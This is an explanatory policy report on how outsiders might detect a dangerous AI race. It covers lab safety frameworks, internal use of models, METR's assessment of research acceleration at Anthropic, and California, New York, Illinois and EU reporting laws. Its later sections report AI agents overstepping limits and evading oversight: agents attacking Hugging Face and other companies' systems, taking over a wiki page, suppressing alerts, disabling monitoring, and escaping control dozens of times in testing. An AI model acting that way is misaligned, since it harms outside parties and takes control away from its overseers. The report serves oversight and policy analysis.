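The two latest editions aren't directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators, scored different companies and changed how they collected information. xAI and Midjourney, both new in 2025, got only 14 points each, and leaving them out raises the average to about 46. In 2024 the companies submitted their own reports, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

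Changes at individual companies are more informative. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. New entrants cannot explain these falls, and harder questions alone probably wouldn't have lowered one company's score eighteen times as much as another's. The clearest evidence of decline is when a company stops disclosing something it used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, gave its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

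The index, however, is of little use for detecting a dangerous race. It appears about once a year, and most of its indicators have nothing to do with safety tests. A lab could halve its safety testing and make up the lost points by publishing its water use. IBM, which scored 95, sells to businesses and isn't among the labs competing at the frontier. The large labs scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these labs want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

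### Safety rules that depend on rivals

On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI revised its safety framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It presented this as a response to changes in the frontier AI landscape. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

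Google DeepMind added a similar provision to its safety framework five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing the new version for the company, said it expanded the risks covered and refined how the company assesses them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the previous version and found that it also let the company consider competitors when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The April 2026 revision keeps this provision for misuse risks. The company argues that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Its stated reason is that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

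The 2026 revision loosened some rules, but according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also made Google DeepMind begin tracking some risks earlier and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

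Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If a careful lab stopped while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of its planned security might be impossible without their help. One executive put more weight on competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

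Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update so far to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. But the old policy was less absolute than its critics remember. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage from it under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

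An appendix to the current policy sets out how competitors affect Anthropic's promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
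| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is an inference, since the appendix doesn't mention this case, which matters most in a dangerous race. Anthropic's promises follow the pattern of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 race model, in which a leader takes full precautions only when its lead is large enough. But Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and its pause on releasing advanced models in November 2026 suggests that it meant this.

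### What such clauses prove

Outsiders find it hardest to establish that a lab reduced its safety effort because of its rivals. Release dates can show only that two events happened close together. A clause like OpenAI's is direct evidence that the lab would respond to competition, because the company says in it that a rival's conduct could lead it to lower its safeguards.

However, this evidence only shows what a lab is prepared to do under certain conditions, and the lab may never do it. Anthropic went further by giving up a commitment because of how it expected other labs to behave, although it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A lab can also weaken a promise without doing less safety work. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons and added the Risk Reports in the same revision.

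The labs have a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected model, safeguards on a second model prevent less harm, and the careful lab loses customers for little benefit. But each lab's standard then depends on the others'. Suppose the safeguards of three labs stop 90%, 80% and 40% of attacks. The first two could both drop to 45% and still truthfully claim to be more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

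Publishing such a clause is also candid. A lab that doesn't mention its rivals may react to them just as strongly, and vaguer language can leave it room to do so. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without a clear justification. Its new wording lets it cut safeguards for any reason, including a rival's launch, and outsiders would learn less from it than from OpenAI's clause. If critics punish only the labs that mention competitors, other labs will learn to use vague wording like xAI's.

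Outsiders should therefore keep every version of each framework and compare the wording, even when a lab announces only improvements. A public list of changes helps. Anthropic's list shows five versions between February and July 2026. Counting revisions would not show whether a lab had loosened its rules, because some revisions tightened them. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

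A revision's date can also look suspicious by coincidence. Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons on 26 May 2026, two days before it released Opus 4.8. But a lab that releases a model every 29 days has about a 10% chance of releasing one in the three days after any given revision. With five revisions, the chance that this happens at least once is about 42%. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether the new model would have passed under the old rule. A lab could show this by assessing its next release under both versions and publishing both results.

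## AI-driven research and models used only inside the lab

Release dates and published safety rules mostly concern models that reach customers. A lab can also use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model about six weeks later, in April. An outsider who judged the company by its products in March would have looked at Claude Opus 4.6 and underestimated the company's capabilities.

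A model that speeds up research helps a lab from the day its staff start using it. Releasing the model takes longer because the lab needs safeguards against misuse and enough chips to serve customers. A release also shows rivals what is possible. A lab in a hurry therefore has a stronger reason to begin internal use early than to release early. It may rush the review before internal use, monitor its AI agents less closely, or check less of the code they write, and outsiders could not detect any of this from its release dates.

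The gap between internal and public models also hides how fast a lab is moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos. Including recent internal models raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9 times. At that rate, six weeks of internal use hides as much progress as 11 weeks used to.

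### Measures of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI systems, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. Some of these measures would also help detect a race, though they weren't designed for that.

| What a lab would measure | What it could show about racing | How it could mislead |
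|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks, in tests or in trials against people | Whether AI is better at capabilities research than at safety research | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Whether capabilities teams are speeding up more than safety teams | People judge their own speed badly |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether managers hand over decisions when a rival gets close | The lab decides which decisions count |
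| How researchers spend their time | Whether they spend less of it checking AI work | Hours don't show how careful the checks were |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | Whether more errors slip through as work speeds up | The results come after the errors |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert controls | Whether the lab presses on despite repeated warnings | A lab that looks less finds less |
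| Researcher headcount, compute use and capital share | How far machines are replacing people | A lab without rivals would automate too |
| Lists of what AI systems may do without asking | When the lab loosened its controls | Practice may differ from the list |

The capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to compute and other capital rather than staff. It is fairly easy to calculate and hard to disguise in audited accounts, but it measures how automated the research is, not how rushed it is.

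Measures of oversight are more relevant. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. Suppose a lab's agents propose 1,000 code changes a week that need checking, and staff check 900. A year later, the agents propose 5,000 and staff check 2,000. The lab can truthfully announce that it has more than doubled its checking, although the gap has grown from 100 changes to 3,000.

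A lab may also do less oversight than it could, to save time or money. If its staff could have checked 4,000 of those changes, but managers told them in the week after a rival's launch to stop at 2,000, the lab gave up safety to keep pace. An outsider would need to know how many changes the staff could have checked, how many they did check, and when managers made the decision.

Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the labs' secrets, but nobody could tell from them whether one lab was reacting to another.

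### What a lab could disclose about its internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. It counts a model as internally deployed if the lab uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. Other definitions cover only models that nobody outside the lab can use, so a lab could stop reporting on a model the day it released it, even while using that model to build its successor.

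Capability disclosures would include scores on a few AI research benchmarks, the model's relation to public models, and the share of internal inference (the computing used to run models) that goes to internally deployed models. Outsiders could then estimate how far the best public models lag behind the most capable models that exist. A lag alone doesn't indicate a dangerous race, since a careful lab may hold a model back to test it.

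Information about how labs use their models internally would be more revealing. Charnock and colleagues want labs to report how long models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. If that proportion fell from 95% to 60% in the month after a rival's launch, outsiders would have dated evidence that the lab reduced its safety effort soon after the launch. A lab could keep the proportion high by asking experts to glance at many changes instead of studying a few, so it should also report its reviewing methods, as Charnock and colleagues propose.

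A lab's disclosure on safety measures would describe its monitoring and how hard the lab had tried to defeat it. Just stating that monitoring exists would be much less useful, because the monitoring may have weaknesses the lab hasn't found. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The disclosure on governance would list prohibited uses of internal models and who has access to them. If the lab dated each change to these rules, the changes could be as informative as changes to a published safety framework.

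Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. On a 90-day schedule alone, the six weeks before the Mythos Preview announcement could have fallen between two reports. A lab might still delay the report by calling a new model an experiment while half its researchers use it. This would be harder if the lab had to record when an employee first used the model for real work and when most researchers got access.

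Publishing these figures could push rivals to automate faster, so Charnock and colleagues would share the most sensitive ones only with auditors or regulators. California already requires quarterly summaries of labs' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but the law doesn't specifically require these figures.

### What the labs have published

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes two views of AI's growing role in research in its account of a July 2025 workshop. Some observers saw a step towards full automation, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software tools. Labs have since published figures that make the second view harder to defend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but has not reached recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and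 develops its own successor without people.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed account of daily work. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

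The 3.1 measures running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, it equals 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, summed over agents working in parallel. An agent that fails all day adds as much as one that succeeds, so the figure doesn't mean OpenAI does research four times as fast.

Agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That share leaves out failures, so if agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks, for example, they finished fewer than 35% alone. People also did nearly all the high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each, but the company's compute had grown too, so better agents may explain only part of the increase.

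OpenAI did not separate safety research from capabilities research in any of these figures. This is a serious omission, because the company wrote in the same post that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Outsiders also cannot rely on labs to report every failure of control. Days earlier, evidence had emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed (Fortune, 2026).

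Anthropic proposed three measures in September: how much AI research is done by AI agents, how well people oversee those agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic reported in July that AI-driven research used 12% of its research compute, but this figure doesn't measure how much that research achieved.

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much this might increase research output. In a simple economic model, if researchers spent half their time coding before AI, eight times the code multiplies their total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. All the models METR tried gave a multiplier above 2. These estimates are based on the assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful, since AI systems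 can easily write ten lines where a person would write four.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown quickly, or he may have been using a looser standard than the October report. Each lab chooses its own measures, so nobody can yet tell from these publications which is automating fastest.

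### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

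METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's central estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period, equivalent to about two years of progress at the earlier pace every year.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
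|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. The estimate of 2 also applies only to well-specified tasks, which mostly have clear answers. A lab's models could improve twice as fast on these tasks but more slowly on messier work.

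METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia, AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

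### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have settled the matter either.

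Outsiders can see how METR got 1.9 from the index, but they cannot check the 80%. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that figure, according to Ajeya Cotra in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He praises the company for allowing the investigation but thinks Congress should subpoena the full report.

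An earlier disagreement shows why it is useful for outsiders to read private documents. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and if automated research is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic suspected was too high, but also said that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

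The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Anthropic had a defensible reason for its public wording, and nothing here shows an intention to deceive. Still, the public read a firm "not yet", while METR read a close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had probably already met it.

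METR had been harsher in its original review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR asked for measurements that would give earlier warning.

### AI or compute?

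METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, the computing used to produce the models. That does not rule out faster growth in *research* compute, which researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

Karthik Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

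software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. If research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 2^0.55, or 1.46 times. But the researchers now have twice as many ideas to test, so the lab has a strong incentive to double their compute. Doubling compute multiplies the speed of progress by another 2^0.45, or 1.37, for a total of 2. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI.

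The argument depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Chips are scarce, and a lab that wants more for research may have to take them from customers or from training. If Anthropic had increased research compute by only 41% while AI doubled its researchers' productivity, AI's share would be 71%, or 57% after the same adjustment. So "less than half" could easily be wrong, although the general point holds unless research compute barely rose.

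METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic added research compute *because* AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither gain, and crediting AI with 80% is reasonable. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a regulator who wants to slow AI development, and he concludes that it favours limits on research compute.

The estimate of how much AI is speeding up the researchers themselves depends heavily on this dispute. Cotra reasons that if capabilities improve twice as fast overall, and training compute does not explain it, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She guesses about ten times, since good ideas get harder to find. If Anthropic instead raised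 research compute in step with AI's help, as Tadepalli assumes, labour would only have to speed up two or three times.

Cotra notes that her estimate is close to informal reports from Anthropic staff of a speed-up of about 12 times. Such reports have been unreliable before. Anthropic staff earlier reported an average productivity gain of 4 times from Mythos Preview, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

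The compute explanation has an advantage for detecting a race because managers decide how many chips researchers get, and a ledger of compute would show whether the extra chips came from customers, new purchases or safety work.

### Telling a race from speed

Acceleration alone is weak evidence of a dangerous race. A lab with no rivals would also want its models to speed up research, and technical advances can cause acceleration on their own. For instance, the acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progress accelerates in 90% of race periods and 80% of others. Observing acceleration would then raise the estimated probability of a race from 30% to only about 33%. The evidence also comes late, because capability scores show acceleration only once a lab has built the better model, as METR (2026)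 pointed out in another July note.

Outsiders would learn more from whether safety work keeps up. In this invented example, two labs both double their pace of capabilities research:

| | Both labs before | Lab A after | Lab B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, units a month | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Safety research, units a month | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Risky AI-written changes that staff check | 90% | 90% | 50% |

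Capability scores would look the same for Lab A and Lab B. Lab A is merely moving fast. Lab B does slightly more safety research than before, but its ratio of safety to capabilities research has fallen from 10% to 6%, and half of its risky changes now go unchecked.

Even Lab B might not be in a race. Chan and colleagues expect that safety research may be harder to speed up because success is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. AI could then widen the gap between capabilities and safety research without any manager deciding to neglect safety. Lab B's response once it noticed the gap would help outsiders judge whether it was racing. It could move people and chips to safety, or slow its capabilities research until the checks caught up. OpenAI did something like this in July when it paused some training to strengthen its controls, though only after its agents had broken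 into other companies' systems. If Lab B's records instead show that managers lowered the required share of checks from 90% to 50% days after a rival's announcement, and wrote that they could not accept the delay, an outsider could fairly call it a dangerous race.

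## What current law makes labs report

The main AI laws require labs to report a good deal, mostly about the risks of particular models. None of them requires a lab to file records that would show managers cutting safety checks after a rival's launch.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

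The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

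Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, the company sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it notifies the office in writing. The company must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the summaries or the incident reports through a records request.

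Only the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company is liable if it fails to file a document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about these risks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, would probably not have qualified. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff who report violations. A safety tester who saw managers halve the testing time would be protected in going to the attorney general only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the cut created a specific and substantial danger or broke the law.

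### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats much of California's wording. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure. The 72 hours begin when a lab has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Labs report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and need its agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation.

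Large developers must also tell the office who owns them. For a privately held company, this means naming everyone with a stake of 5% or more.

The most promising provision for detecting a race lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore ask labs for planned and actual testing dates without a new statute.

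Illinois went further by requiring labs to hire an independent auditor each year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. Its deadline for reporting incidents and its penalties match New York's.

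The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed bars the auditor and the lab from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read unredacted documents. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

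The Senate's text also requires auditors to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the rules. No other law described here comes as close to requiring a check on whether safety staff can stop a release. But the auditor mostly checks whether a lab follows its own framework, so a lab that promised little will pass easily. And because audits are annual, a cut in safety work could stay hidden for a year or more.

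### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. None of the three state laws requires notice of a training run. The Act also requires the provider to evaluate the model, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep technical documentation that includes training compute and time. The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation.

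Labs can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks, evaluations and safeguards, normally by the time they put the model on the European market. They have 2 to 15 days to file a first incident report, depending on the harm. They also promise to give the people who manage these risks enough staff, money and compute, but they don't have to publish the amounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply with the Act.

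### Early access for the US government

Congress has passed no equivalent law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

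If labs give officials a planned release date along with the model, the government could notice when a lab moves up a launch after a rival's. Outsiders can't find out whether this happens. The Information reported in early November that the administration would not disclose how the arrangement works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

### The indicators against the laws

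In the table, "public" means anyone can read the information, and "government" means only officials receive it. The EU entries include what signatories of the code have agreed to do.

| Indicator | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 or 2028 | European Union | US early access (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Not required | Not required | Not required | Government: notice at 10²⁵ operations | Not required |
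| Compute allocation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Safety staffing | Not required | Not required | Numbers not required; public audit covers senior staff's authority | Numbers not required | Not required |
| Testing time | Days not required; results public | Days not required; results public | Days not required; results public | Government: account of evaluations | Not required; officials may test early |
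| Release timing | Public: actual date only | Public: actual date only | Public: actual date only | Government: report due by release | Not required; officials may learn the date early |
| Research automation | Government: summaries of internal-use risk | Government: summaries of internal-use risk | Government: summaries of internal-use risk | Government: only as part of risk reports | Not required |
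| Incidents | Government: 15 days | Government: 72 hours | Government: 72 hours | Government: 2 to 15 days | Not required |

These laws require labs to report how risky a model is, but seldom how their safety effort changes under competition. They cover incidents best, but incidents come after the race has done damage. They also make labs publish release dates, which outsiders could see anyway. No regime requires labs to report how they divide their compute, although a sudden change in that division would be some of the best evidence of a race.

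A lab could drop 30 of its 50 planned tests after a rival's launch, summarise the other 20 in its transparency report, and still comply with all three state laws, as long as its framework didn't promise more. A careful lab that had planned only 20 tests from the start could file the same report.

The main exception is the rule on changes to safety frameworks. A lab that loosened its framework because of a rival would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days, and a misleading justification could bring a penalty. But the rule doesn't cover a lab that cuts its safety effort without changing its framework. Labs also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because breaking a specific promise can break the law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said of SB 53 that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated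 California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Enforcement so far

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

This is unsurprising given how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, a term whose definition includes the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI said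 in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to the definition, but the lab is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a framework to comply with the law, promising to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It assessed the last two under its older safety framework, which has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. Outsiders can easily verify that the tiers are missing, but this doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the underlying tests or that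 competition contributed to the omission.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

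Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face hack. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53.

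The lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That is long enough for three more releases at the company's average pace in 2026. California does not appear to have collected a fine under SB 53 yet.

The complaint has nonetheless revealed more to the public than the mandatory reports have. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company refused to give details of all these incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a company without rivals could have the same culture. But if the case proceeds, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that show why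 managers went ahead.

The public has so far learned nothing from the confidential reports. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. All three will be anonymised and aggregated, so a total of 12 incidents in a year, for example, would not show whether one lab had ten of them in the month after a rival's launch.

### Weaknesses in California's approach

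SB 53 relies on labs to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government verifies what they say. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, support this approach as a first step but see three main weaknesses. California needs more capable organisations to evaluate models and assess labs, it needs to receive enough information about serious incidents, and it needs a response to AI that fully automates AI research. (One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

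All three weaknesses make a race harder to detect. Without enough qualified assessors, regulators must rely largely on what labs choose to tell them. The Hugging Face attack shows how much can fall below the reporting threshold. Labs describe the risk from internal models in their quarterly summaries, but they don't have to report how much research those models do or whether people still check it.

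California is trying to fix some of these problems. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

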